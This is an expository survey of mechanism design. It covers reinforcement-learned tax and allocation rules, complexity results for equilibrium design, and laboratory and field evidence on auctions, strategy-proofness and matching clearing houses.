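Nobody could write down such a table for an economy in which people move around, trade and build for a thousand days. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) replaces the equilibrium with simulated workers who learn by *reinforcement learning*, trial and error that makes rewarded actions more frequent. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone on a map, sell them to each other and build houses for money. The workers differ in skill, which determines how much they earn per house. A planner, also a learning program, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the workers. Its inputs include incomes and trades but not skills.

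The workers and the planner learn at the same time, so each keeps changing the problem the other is solving. High taxes early in training can also teach workers that working is never worth the effort. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in a penalty for working, then phased in taxes, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimize.

They first checked the method in a simple economy where each worker makes one decision. The planner found almost the same tax rates as a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal there. In the larger economy, the learned taxes did better than the formula on both of the goals they tried:

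| Goal | Gain over Saez's formula, 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| total welfare, with more weight on the poor | 8% | 2% |
| equality multiplied by total income | 12% | 8.6% |

Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder made that builder buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the workers who sold them. The formula also needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. An ordinary regression on the simulated data gave 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3, and Zheng and colleagues used a value like that in the comparison. The learned schedule taxed some high incomes at lower rates, so the workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, but the learned taxes still kept their advantage.

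An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), also tested a learned tax schedule on people. Groups of four played five-minute games for money, but they could not trade because no trading screen proved usable. The learned schedule did about as well as Saez's on equality multiplied by income, and better than all its rivals on a measure that gives poorer players more weight. The data came from 111 games, after the researchers dropped 14 with very low output, and some players had spent their time blocking others in. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, call the results "somewhat equivocal" and note that the 2021 taxes exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Zheng and colleagues warned that their results were not ready for use as policy.

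### Preparing for the worst response

A simulation like this shows one way the players might respond, but they may respond differently. In the earlier example, the employer's two workers may both work or both shirk when each is offered a bonus of just over 2. If the simulated workers happen to learn to work, these bonuses look sufficient, and the employer won't discover that they aren't until real workers shirk.

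Zhao, Trott and colleagues, in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2023), have the designer maximize the result under the worst response in some set:

max over *r* of the minimum, over *σ* in *X*(*r*), of *u*(*r*, *σ*).

Here *u* is the designer's payoff, and *X*(*r*) contains every coarse correlated equilibrium under the rules *r*. By this standard, the employer must pay the unequal bonuses of just over 4 and just over 2.

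Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard in general. Even finding one that is any worse for the designer than the best one can be NP-hard, so a program may have no practical way to check whether it has tested a design at all severely. Zhao and colleagues prove that the task becomes manageable in *smooth* games, where selfish play can fall only a limited distance short of the best joint result. For instance, on a road network where delays rise in proportion to traffic, an efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium at least 40% as harmful as the worst one, however the designer measures harm.

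The set *X*(*r*) can also include responses that are not quite rational. Real players may want slightly different things from the simulated ones, or may not bother to change their behaviour for a small gain. Zhao and colleagues show that the set can cover such players if it also includes every distribution from which nobody could gain more than some amount *ε* by changing their behaviour. For example, if the employer's workers ignore gains of less than 0.1, the bonuses must rise to 4.4 and 2.2.

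In practice, Zhao and colleagues train the simulated players to harm the designer and penalize any player who gives up more than *ε* of their own payoff to do so. The guarantee for smooth games doesn't apply to this version, which uses standard learning algorithms. In the AI Economist's simulated economy, it produced taxes that raised welfare by up to 15%, even when the taxpayers were a type of learner the designer had not trained against. This is good evidence that training against hostile responses helps, but the test taxpayers were still simulated.

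### Subsidies under a budget

If the designer can describe the whole game exactly, a program can check every equilibrium instead of sampling bad ones. In *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) study never-ending games in which players move simultaneously and care about their average payoff per step. They call the task *equilibrium design* because the designer only adds rewards, without changing the rules.

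In their example, two robots carry parcels back and forth across a small grid. Each can pass through either of two middle squares, and either route earns it an average of 1/2 per step. Some equilibria keep the robots apart, but in others they repeatedly meet in the same square and may collide. The designer can offer the first robot one extra unit each time it completes a trip through one square, and the second robot the same for each trip through the other. Each robot then averages 1 on its rewarded route and less on any other, so every equilibrium avoids repeated meetings.

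The designer can attach a reward to any combination of a player and a state of the game, as long as the rewards add up to no more than a budget. A player collects the reward on every visit to that state, so the budget limits the size of the rewards but not the total paid over time. With two players, ten states and a budget of 5, there are 53,130 possible schemes.

Gutierrez and colleagues ask whether some scheme within the budget makes at least one equilibrium satisfy a stated property, which is partial implementation, or makes all of them satisfy it, which is full implementation. They state the properties in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which can express conditions such as "the robots never share a square". They also consider a simpler part of it called GR(1), for conditions of the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening too". The complexity of each version is:

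| Question | LTL, some or all equilibria | GR(1), some equilibrium | GR(1), all equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scheme within the budget? | PSPACE | NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| What is the smallest budget that works? | FPSPACE | FPᴺᴾ | FP with a Σ₂ᴾ oracle |
| Is this budget exactly the smallest? | PSPACE | Dᴾ | D₂ᴾ |
| Is the cheapest scheme unique? | PSPACE | Δ₂ᴾ | Δ₃ᴾ |
| Can a scheme also guarantee a level of welfare? | PSPACE | NP | Σ₂ᴾ |

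Each problem is complete for its class, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in that class. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly not in a reasonable time. Checking an LTL property is already this hard with one player and no budget, so ruling out bad equilibria doesn't move the problem into a harder class. Ruling them out does make the problem harder for GR(1) properties. Someone who proposes a scheme for a single good equilibrium can supply evidence that is quick to check, but a scheme for all equilibria also requires checking that no bad one remains, which is itself hard. An *oracle* in the table is a hypothetical device that instantly solves any problem in the named class.

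### Working from observed play

Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the designer knows every player's payoffs, but *Data-Driven Automated Mechanism Design using Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) assumes that the designer sees only what the players do. Its method adapts a test that economists use to check whether fixed preferences can explain a shopper's purchases. They can't if the shopper buys A when B is cheaper and, on another day, buys B when A is cheaper.

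Snow and Krishnamurthy apply the same idea to a whole group. The designer observes the group's equilibrium choices under different limits on what the players can do, and a linear program checks whether any utility functions exist for which those choices maximize the players' total utility. If none exist, the program measures how far the choices are from meeting this condition, a number they call the *Pareto gap*. The designer then tries a small change to all the mechanism's settings in a random direction and another in the opposite direction, and moves the settings in whichever direction gave the smaller gap. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that this process converges to a mechanism with no gap, under conditions that include the players being in equilibrium whenever the designer observes them.

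The method needs no payments, reports or knowledge of anyone's payoffs. However, the test checks only whether *some* utility functions fit, and these may not be the players' real ones. Players who are still learning the latest version of the rules would also give misleading data.

Players' learning can help a regulator discover a platform's hidden rules. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, point out that different rules can have identical equilibria. If both players in the colour game always choose red, an observer can't tell whether red pays 480 or 4,800. But while players are still learning, they move faster toward actions that pay much more. DIML searches for rules that would explain these movements, and has to assume a particular model of how players learn. It can recover only differences between payoffs, since adding the same amount to every option changes nobody's choice. The tests used simulated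 players, some in groups of a hundred.

### A rule chosen by vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained their simulated players to imitate people. In their investment game at DeepMind, one player receives 10 coins a round and three others receive between 2 and 10 each. Players can keep their coins or put them into a fund, which grows by 60%. The designer decides how to divide the fund. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others put in both of their 2 coins, so that the fund grows from 11 to 17.6:

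| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares encourage free riding, because players get back only 0.4 of each coin they put in. The libertarian rule removes that problem but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in the example loses half of the coins they put in. In the experiments, poorer players increased their contributions over time under this rule, but richer players didn't.

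Koster and colleagues collected data from people playing the game and trained neural networks to play and vote as they did. A second program then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to use in a final paid round. The researchers added the new data and repeated the process. The final rule won every comparison:

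| Rival | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| libertarian | 60.8% |
| liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| rule trained on rational simulated players | 57.2% |
| trained human referees | 63.3% |

The learned rule is similar to the liberal egalitarian rule, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule is small and disappears where the initial inequality is greatest. The 61 referees had about an hour's training and an incentive of £2 per vote, but they gave too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had.

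Trained on simulated players who only maximize their own returns, instead of on human data, the program paid mainly the three poorer players, who form a majority. When people played under this rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. With equal endowments, this rule was about as popular as the one learned from human data, so the rational model was good enough in that case.

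Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the imitation approach is circular, because the designer needs a model of how people behave under the best rule but can only collect data under rules that already exist. A later method, HCMD-zero, starts with a random rule, collects votes, trains a slightly better rule on imitations of those voters, and tries it on new people. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by researchers.

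### Sustaining a shared pool

A popular mechanism does not necessarily make players richer, so the research group's next project targeted the total amount players took home. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the designer hands out money from a pool of 200 to four players, who can keep it all or return some. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200. If the designer hands out the whole pool equally, each player can keep about 14 of their 50 each round without shrinking the pool. If they keep more, the pool may eventually run out.

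In the main experiment, 640 people played in groups of four for up to 40 rounds. Equal allocation usually failed because players kept too much, and only 5% of those games lasted to the end. Allocation in proportion to what each player had last returned kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players still receiving money, because a player who returned little received little and then had little to return. Players earned about 150% more under the learned rule than under proportional allocation, with much less inequality. The learned rule kept 65% of games going, and in more than half of those all four players were still active at the end.

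The learned rule was more generous when the pool was full, and it cut off players who returned too little but soon let them back in. The researchers turned this pattern into a simple formula that they could explain to players. The formula sustained the pool as well as the network did, and players preferred it. The network was mainly useful here for finding an idea that people could then write down as an ordinary rule.

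Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as largely at a "proof-of-concept stage". They warn that models that imitate past behaviour can fail to predict a sudden shift from one equilibrium to another, such as when so many people own telephones that everyone else wants one. People may also behave differently once they know that their choices will train the next rule. A player who hopes for larger handouts could deliberately return less during the trials, and none of these training methods is guaranteed to withstand that.

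## Laboratory tests with people

Koster and colleagues used experiments to find new rules. Most laboratory work on mechanism design instead tests whether, under existing rules, people play as the theorems about those rules assume. The second-price auction should be the easiest case, since bidding one's value is best whatever the others do.

### Overbidding in sealed auctions

In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) ran sealed-bid auctions with MBA and advanced economics students at the University of Houston. Each bidder started with $10, drew a new value between $0 and $28.30 for every auction, and saw all the bids and values afterwards. The students played first-price, second-price and third-price auctions. The third-price auction exists only in laboratories, and bidders in it can gain by bidding above their values. For example, a bidder with a value of 10 whose rivals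 bid 11 and 6 can win by bidding 12, and pays only the third-highest bid, 6.

With five bidders, the results were:

| Winner pays | Equilibrium bid for a value of $15 | Bids below value | Within 5 cents of value | Above value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own bid | $12 | 92.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| second-highest bid | $15 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| third-highest bid | $20 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 89.8% |

When the price rule changed, the students changed their bids in the direction the theory predicts. But in the second-price auction, where the theory's prediction is firmest, only about a quarter of the bids matched it. With ten bidders, 57.9% of bids were still too high. On average, bidders bid about a dollar more than their value, regardless of what that value was.

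Experience did little to reduce overbidding. Overbidding costs a bidder money only if the second-highest bid falls between their value and their bid. With five bidders, the winner lost money in about a quarter of the auctions, so any one bidder lost money only about 5% of the time. Otherwise, an overbidder either lost the auction or won at an acceptable price, and could easily conclude that bidding high had helped. Only 2 of 21 bidders bid exactly their value throughout the last five or more rounds of a series.

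### Obvious strategy-proofness

In an *ascending clock auction*, the price rises and each bidder decides when to quit. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final rival quit. Planning to quit at 10 is equivalent to bidding 10 in a sealed second-price auction, and *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recounts that Vickrey called the two formats "logically isomorphic". Yet Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Levin found in 1987 that clock bidders settled on quitting at their true values after a few rounds, while sealed bidders did not settle on bidding theirs.

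Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed an explanation. Take a recommended strategy *S* and any other strategy *S*′, and find each point where the two first call for different actions. *S* is *obviously dominant* if, at every such point,

best possible payoff from *S*′ ≤ worst possible payoff from *S*,

where the best and worst cases cover everything the other players might do. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every type of every player has an obviously dominant strategy. For a bidder with a value of 10, the comparisons are:

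| Decision | Best result of departing from honesty | Worst result of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid: 11 instead of 10 | wins at a price of 0, gains 10 | doesn't win, gains 0 |
| Clock at 6: quit instead of staying | gains 0 | stays until 10 without winning, gains 0 |
| Clock at 10: stay instead of quitting | wins at 10 or more, gains at most 0 | quits, gains 0 |

The clock auction meets the condition at every price, but the sealed-bid auction does not. A bidder has to reason case by case to see that a sealed bid of 10 is better than one of 11. For example, if 11 would win at a price of 8, so would 10.

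Some people find it hard to work out which action is best for each thing another player might do. Suppose a player likes outcome A best, then B, then C, then D. Left leads to A or C and Right leads to B or D, depending on what a second player does. In one game, the second player's choice determines whether Left gives A and Right gives B, or Left gives C and Right gives D, so Left is always better. In another game, the pairs are A and D, or C and B, so Right is sometimes better. A player who knows only which outcomes each action can lead to can't tell these two games apart. Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that such a player can recognize as dominant.

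They also protect players who can't check whether the organizer is honest. In a sealed auction, a dishonest auctioneer could invent a second bid just below the highest one, so bidders would have a reason to bid less than their value. In a clock auction, an invented rival can push up the price, but a bidder's best plan is still to stay until the price reaches their value.

Few mechanisms are obviously strategy-proof. Li shows that when players can pay money and the only decision is who gets an item or service that is the same for everyone, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially some kind of clock auction. *Top trading cycles*, a procedure in which people who each own one good swap them in rings, has no obviously strategy-proof version for three or more people.

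### Clocks against sealed bids

Earlier comparisons of the two auction formats had used only a few groups. Li recruited 144 people at Ohio State University and divided them into 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten sealed second-price auctions and half played ten clock auctions, with values between $10 and $130. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a secret amount between $0 and $3, and paid that bid plus the secret amount. The variant tested whether people did better with clocks only because they had seen such auctions before.

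Li measured how far the second-highest bid was from the second-highest value, which is the error in the final price under the ordinary rules:

| Auction | Rounds | Average error, sealed bids | Average error, clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar variant | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

If everyone had played the dominant strategy, the winner of a standard auction would have earned about $4 on average, which is less than the typical error in a sealed bid. Clock auctions also helped the four language models tested in *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026). The models tended to bid too low rather than too high, and their bids were closer to their values in a clock auction.

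In Li's third comparison, four players each received one of four money prizes, worth between $0 and $1.25, without bidding. A random priority order determined who chose first. In one version, all players submitted rankings of the prizes, and a computer gave each player the highest-ranked prize still available. In the other, players took turns picking a prize. Ranking the prizes by value is a dominant strategy in the first version, but only the second is obviously strategy-proof. Prizes went to the wrong people in 36% of the games with rankings and 7% of those with turns. Many of the players who ranked the prizes incorrectly had put the second-best prize first.

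### Which part of the clock helps

A clock auction differs from a sealed one in several ways. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated them in a 2022 experiment in Berlin, with 64 to 72 people in each format. They repeated Li's two auctions and added versions in between. In one, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play them out. In another, they bid on a live clock that didn't show when rivals quit. After the first three rounds, the total reduction in bidding errors broke down as follows:

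| Change | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|
| Watching a clock resolve sealed bids | about 50% |
| Bidding live on the clock | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Seeing rivals quit | almost 40% |

Only the second change makes honest bidding obviously dominant, and it had the smallest effect. People did better with live clocks in the first round, but by the second round those who had watched a clock resolve their sealed bids had caught up. Those who never saw a clock began by bidding too low, but eventually about 40% of their bids were more than €1 too high, compared with less than 20% in every other format.

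Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, offers a different explanation of why clocks help. At each price on the clock, the bidder compares quitting now with quitting one step later. The two plans lead to different results only if the last rival quits at exactly this price, so the bidder has a single case to consider. A clock that plays out a sealed bid draws attention to the same comparison.

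Zhang also shows that whether a strategy is "obviously" dominant doesn't always match how easy it is to find. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is clearly best, since each step up adds 1 whatever the other player does. But it isn't obviously dominant, because 10 might earn only 10 while 9 might earn 209. Conversely, if White has a winning strategy in chess, that strategy is obviously dominant but hard to find.

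The Berlin results fit Zhang's account, but Zhang concedes that people may simply have learned from watching their bids play out. The account also doesn't explain why seeing rivals quit helps so much. In 2009, Kagel and Levin found a similar effect in auctions of several identical units, where a rising price brought people significantly closer to honest bidding only when they could see others drop out. In that version, honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy, because it is best only if the others bid honestly too.

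Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov (2024) tested a halfway version of picking in turn. Players pick from a menu, but the pick is tentative, and if the mechanism rejects it they pick again from a smaller menu. Because of the possible rejection, this isn't obviously strategy-proof. Zhang reports these rates of truthful play:

| Mechanism | Full ranking | Tentative picks | Obviously strategy-proof version |
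|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship (players choose in priority order) | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, restricted priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, other priorities | 35% | 55% | none exists |

People played truthfully most often under the obviously strategy-proof mechanism. But they liked the objects they received no better than under tentative picks, which suggests that many of the remaining mistakes under tentative picks didn't affect what people received.

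In a 2026 experiment, Alexander Brown, Daniel Stephenson and Rodrigo Velez found a case where obvious strategy-proofness didn't improve the outcome. They studied the *uniform rule*, which divides a fixed amount by giving everybody what they ask for up to a common cap. If three people want 2, 6 and 8 units and only 12 are available, the cap is 5 and they get 2, 5 and 5. In the obviously strategy-proof version, people decide step by step whether to stop or take one more unit. Each choice was more often right than when people simply stated how much they wanted, but the group reached the intended division no more often, because the procedure requires several moves and the mistakes added up.

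### Strategy-proof mechanisms with bad equilibria

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) suggested that strategy-proof mechanisms fail in the laboratory partly because many of them have other Nash equilibria with the wrong outcome. A person who doesn't notice the dominant strategy may still find a good reply to what the others are doing, which is enough if every Nash equilibrium gives the right outcome. They call a mechanism *secure* if it has dominant strategies and all its Nash equilibria give the right outcome.

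The *pivotal mechanism*, the version of VCG for a yes-or-no public project, is not secure. Suppose a project costs 20, and two people who value it at 9 and 13 would share the cost equally. If they report honestly, the project goes ahead. If they instead report 5 and 10, it is rejected. The first person doesn't want to pay 10 for something worth 9. The second could get the project approved by reporting 15, but would then pay 10 plus a tax of 5 for something worth 13. Neither gains by changing only their own report, so these reports are an equilibrium, even though the project is worth more to the two of them than it costs.

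Some other Groves schemes are secure. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing a temperature, and each person's discomfort is the square of the distance between the temperature and their ideal. The mechanism picks the average of their reported ideals and charges each person the discomfort implied by the other's report. If Alice's ideal is 4 and Bob reports 10, an honest report from Alice sets the temperature at 7, and her total loss, discomfort plus charge, is 3² + 3² = 18. If she reported 5, her loss would be 3.5² + 2.5² = 18.5. Telling the truth is Alice's only best reply to any report from Bob, and the same holds for Bob, so no false report can be part of an equilibrium.

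Cason, Saijo and colleagues, in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, compared a pivotal mechanism with a secure Groves mechanism. In an earlier test of the pivotal mechanism, Greg Attiyeh and colleagues found in 2000 that fewer than 10% of bids were truthful in groups of five or ten people who had only an explanation of the rules. Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori raised the share of truthful bids from 16% to 47% in 2001 by also handing out payoff tables. Cason and colleagues therefore used pairs of players and gave them payoff tables without explaining the rules, so that complicated instructions couldn't account for any difference between the mechanisms. People chose dominant strategies significantly more often in the secure mechanism.

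Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, concluded that a strategy-proof mechanism may not work well, at least in the laboratory, unless it is secure, and that hardly any mechanisms are. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. In a secure mechanism like the temperature example, every false report lowers the person's payoff, while in a pivotal mechanism most false reports change nothing, so people may have been more truthful just because mistakes reduced their payoffs more. Li's results also show that security isn't necessary. People mostly bid honestly in a clock auction, even though it has the same kind of bad equilibrium as a sealed second-price auction, where one bidder quits at once because the other plans to stay in until 100.

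*The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of deciding on the project above, with a cost of 20 and values of 9 and 13. Under the pivotal mechanism, if both players report honestly, the project is built, but the first player loses 1 and the second pays a tax of 1 that goes to neither player. Under the voluntary contribution mechanism, each player offers a contribution, which is refunded if the total falls short of 20. Offers of 8 and 12 are an equilibrium in which each player gains 1, but two offers of 0 are also an equilibrium. In the experiment, the pivotal mechanism got the project built more often, while voluntary contributions gave the players more of the possible gains and less often left someone worse off.

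### Mechanisms built to have only good equilibria

Mechanisms designed for full implementation require more reasoning from the players. Sefton and Yavaş's participants soon switched from blue to red in the Abreu-Matsushima mechanism. Cutting the game into more pieces makes the mechanism stronger in theory, but it didn't reliably help, and in one of their two games it made the mechanism work less well. *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* (2002), which they wrote with Elena Katok, compares the mechanism with one in which players move in turn and have to reason backward from the last move. It reports that people carried out only a limited number of steps of either kind of reasoning.

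Antonio Cabrales, Gary Charness and Luis Corchón tested Maskin's mechanism in *An Experiment on Nash Implementation* (2003), using groups of three people, three states, three outcomes and a small version of the integer game. The groups reached the desired outcome in a large majority of cases, and more often when some dissenters had to pay a fine. This suggests that people may rarely start an integer game when agreeing on the truth is an obvious alternative, though it doesn't answer the theoretical objection to such games.

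Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening describe a different problem with multi-stage mechanisms in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021). These mechanisms rely on one player challenging the other's lies, and people retaliate against challengers even when the challenge is justified. In the contract between a buyer and a seller from Aghion and colleagues, a buyer whom the seller has caught lying is supposed to accept the offer at 6, but he can retaliate by refusing it, which costs him only 1 on average. The seller then pays 9 instead of receiving 15, a loss of 24 if she has no use for the good herself. A seller who expects this will not challenge the lie.

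Fehr and colleagues found that a model in which people return kindness and unkindness explained their results. They used it to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty. Their evidence also gives another reason for the lies that Aghion, Fehr and colleagues had observed when both players knew the good's value. A threat can be credible without any doubt about the value if the other player is angry enough to carry it out.

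### Convergence in public-goods mechanisms

The best support for the theory comes from the experiments on stability. In *Learning and Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision* (1998), Yan Chen and Fang-Fang Tang confirmed Chen and Plott's finding that the Groves-Ledyard mechanism does much better with a punishment parameter of 100 than with 1. They also tested Walker's mechanism, which is unstable, and it did worse than either version of Groves-Ledyard. All of these mechanisms have efficient equilibria, so the differences could not have been predicted from equilibria alone.

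Parameters of 1 and 100 are too far apart to show whether the improvement begins at 30, where errors start to shrink, or at 80, where the game becomes supermodular. In *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (2004), Chen and Robert Gazzale tested a different game with a parameter set below, near, at or above the point where the game becomes supermodular. Groups far below that point converged poorly. Groups slightly below it converged about as well as groups at it, and raising the parameter far above it brought no significant further improvement. Supermodularity is therefore a useful guide to convergence but not a sharp threshold, which fits Healy and Mathevet's view that the size of people's reactions matters more than their direction.

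In *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (2006), Paul Healy compared five ways of funding a public good, using groups of five people who knew only their own preferences. The methods included voluntary contributions, the Groves-Ledyard and Walker mechanisms, and VCG, which Homma and colleagues report was the most efficient. A simple model in which people respond to what the others have recently done, as the stability theorems assume, predicted their behaviour well.

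Convergence to equilibrium can still be too slow or too expensive to be useful. Saijo cites experiments in which the same people needed several hundred rounds of the Groves-Ledyard mechanism to converge, and doubts that anyone could use a mechanism that takes even a hundred. When experimenters chose parameters that made Chen's Lindahl mechanism supermodular, people faced extreme taxes, and the mechanism produced enormous deficits and surpluses.

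### Stakes, practice and students

Because people may not think hard about a prize of a dollar, Li repeated the test with higher stakes. Another 404 participants played the prize-choosing game only once, for prizes of up to $15 instead of $1.25. The prizes went to the wrong people in 40% of the games with rankings and 8% of those with turns. Neither rate was significantly different from that in the first round of the low-stakes version (44% and 17%). Participants who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average. Taking turns kept its advantage when the stakes were twelve times higher, but $15 is still far less than people have at stake when they bid for a house.

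Practice matters more. Li's instructions didn't mention dominant strategies, and each format lasted only ten rounds. In Berlin, the gap between sealed-bid and clock formats narrowed over the course of twenty auctions until it was only borderline significant, although the last ten used Li's unfamiliar variant. These experiments are therefore more informative about people who use a mechanism for the first time without advice, as many families do when they apply for a school, than about companies that bid every day or hire an auction consultant. An organizer could also tell participants to be honest, but participants may have reason to doubt the advice. Li notes that Google's advertising materials seemed to imply that its ad auction was strategy-proof when it wasn't.

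Most of the participants were students. The experimenters assigned them to formats at random, so the comparisons between formats are sound for the people who took part. The Berlin experiment reproduced Li's results for both auctions almost exactly, in another country and language. But it also used students, and the share of people who overbid could be quite different among professional buyers or the general public. Inexperience with small sums can't fully explain misreporting, though. Zhang cites studies by Alex Rees-Jones and by Avinatan Hassidim and colleagues, which found that applicants also misreport their preferences to strategy-proof clearing houses when their careers are at stake.

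## Mechanisms in use

The clearing house that assigns new doctors to American hospitals offers more than 40,000 posts a year. It uses a version of *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Applicants rank hospitals, hospitals rank applicants, and a computer works out who goes where. Suppose there are three applicants and three hospitals with one post each:

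| Applicant | Ranking | Hospital | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City, North, South | City | Ana, Cleo, Ben |
| Ben | City, North, South | North | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| Cleo | North, South, City | South | Ana, Cleo, Ben |

- *Round 1.* Everyone applies to their first choice. City receives Ana and Ben, keeps Ana and rejects Ben. North keeps Cleo for now.
- *Round 2.* Ben applies to North, which prefers him to Cleo. It keeps Ben and rejects Cleo.
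- *Round 3.* Cleo applies to South, which has a free post. Nobody is left without a place, so the matches become final.

The result is *stable*, meaning that no applicant and hospital would both rather have each other than the match they got. Ben would prefer City, but City rejected him for Ana, and a hospital replaces an applicant only with one it likes better. The same reasoning applies to any set of rankings.

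Honesty is a dominant strategy for the applicants. Ben lost nothing by trying City first, because North compared him with Cleo by its own ranking, regardless of when he applied. Hospitals don't have the same guarantee. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can make honesty dominant for both sides.

In general, the side that makes the offers does at least as well as it would in any other stable matching. The American match originally favoured the hospitals, and in the 1990s students objected. Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned it so that, from 1998, applicants made the offers. When they ran both versions on past rankings, about one applicant in a thousand got a different post. The redesign also had to handle couples who wanted posts near each other. A stable matching may not exist when couples take part, but the new algorithm found one in every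 past year they tested.

### Which rules survived

In the late 1960s, several British regions set up clearing houses because hospitals were hiring medical students long before they graduated. The regions chose different procedures, and in 1991 Roth compared eight of them. Two always produced stable matchings, and both were still in use. The regions had abandoned four of the other six.

Newcastle's procedure failed because it could leave an applicant and a hospital unmatched to each other even though both preferred that match to the ones they got. It multiplied the rank an applicant gave a hospital by the rank the hospital gave the applicant, and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. In the example, Ana and City come first with a product of 1. Cleo ranks North first and North ranks her third, for a product of 3, while Ben and North rank each other second, for a product of 4. North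 therefore gets Cleo and Ben gets South, although Ben prefers North to South and North prefers Ben to Cleo.

Ben could have avoided this by ranking North first. He could have done even better by calling North beforehand and agreeing that each would rank the other first. Within three years, 80% of the lists in Newcastle named only one partner, with whom the applicant or hospital had already made a deal, so the clearing house was just recording the kind of deals it was supposed to prevent.

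This evidence is valuable because no short experiment can show whether rules will last for decades. Eight procedures are a small sample, though, and the regions may have differed in other ways. Edinburgh is a closer comparison because it dropped an unstable procedure introduced in 1967 and kept the stable one that replaced it in 1969. The two unstable procedures that survived, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital, served the smallest markets, where Roth suggested that social pressure could discourage early deals. John Kagel and Roth later tested the Newcastle rule and deferred acceptance in laboratory markets that were otherwise identical. Early deals continued under the Newcastle rule but gradually declined under deferred acceptance.

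Boston used to fill each school first with children who had ranked it first, so families had a reason not to rank a popular school first, even if they preferred it. Sönmez (2023) recounts in *Minimalist Market Design* how Boston replaced this rule in 2005, England banned it in 2007 and Chicago reformed its own system in 2009.

### Misreporting when careers are at stake

Alex Rees-Jones surveyed American medical students who had recently submitted their lists for the residency match, and about 17% said they had not ranked hospitals in their true order of preference. Some had reasons such as a partner's wishes, but about 5% had been trying to improve their chances, which is pointless under these rules. Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek then gave 1,714 students a similar matching task with cash rewards immediately after the real match, and 23% misreported their preferences despite having just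 used such a mechanism.

A better test uses choices where the right answer is obvious. Israeli graduate programmes in psychology offer some places with a scholarship and some without, and applicants rank the two separately. The scholarship has no conditions, so anyone who wants the programme should rank the funded place higher. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found that about 19% of the applicants whose lists allowed this check ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. Weaker applicants did so more often.

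Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó found the same mistake in Hungarian college admissions, where applicants can rank a course with and without a tuition waiver. Between 2009 and 2013, at least 10% of applicants gave up a free chance of a waiver worth thousands of dollars. Many lost nothing because they would not have qualified anyway. When an applicant did lose a waiver, it went to another student, and on balance these mistakes moved waivers from richer students to poorer ones. After a reform made waivers harder to get, more applicants left them off their rankings.

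These shares underestimate misreporting, because the test can't detect an applicant who hides a preference for one university over another. They also overstate the damage, because applicants are more likely to leave out an option they don't expect to get. The harm falls on applicants who underestimate their chances. Misreporting also makes clearing houses harder to evaluate, because a researcher who treats the lists as true preferences will conclude that some applicants dislike scholarships.

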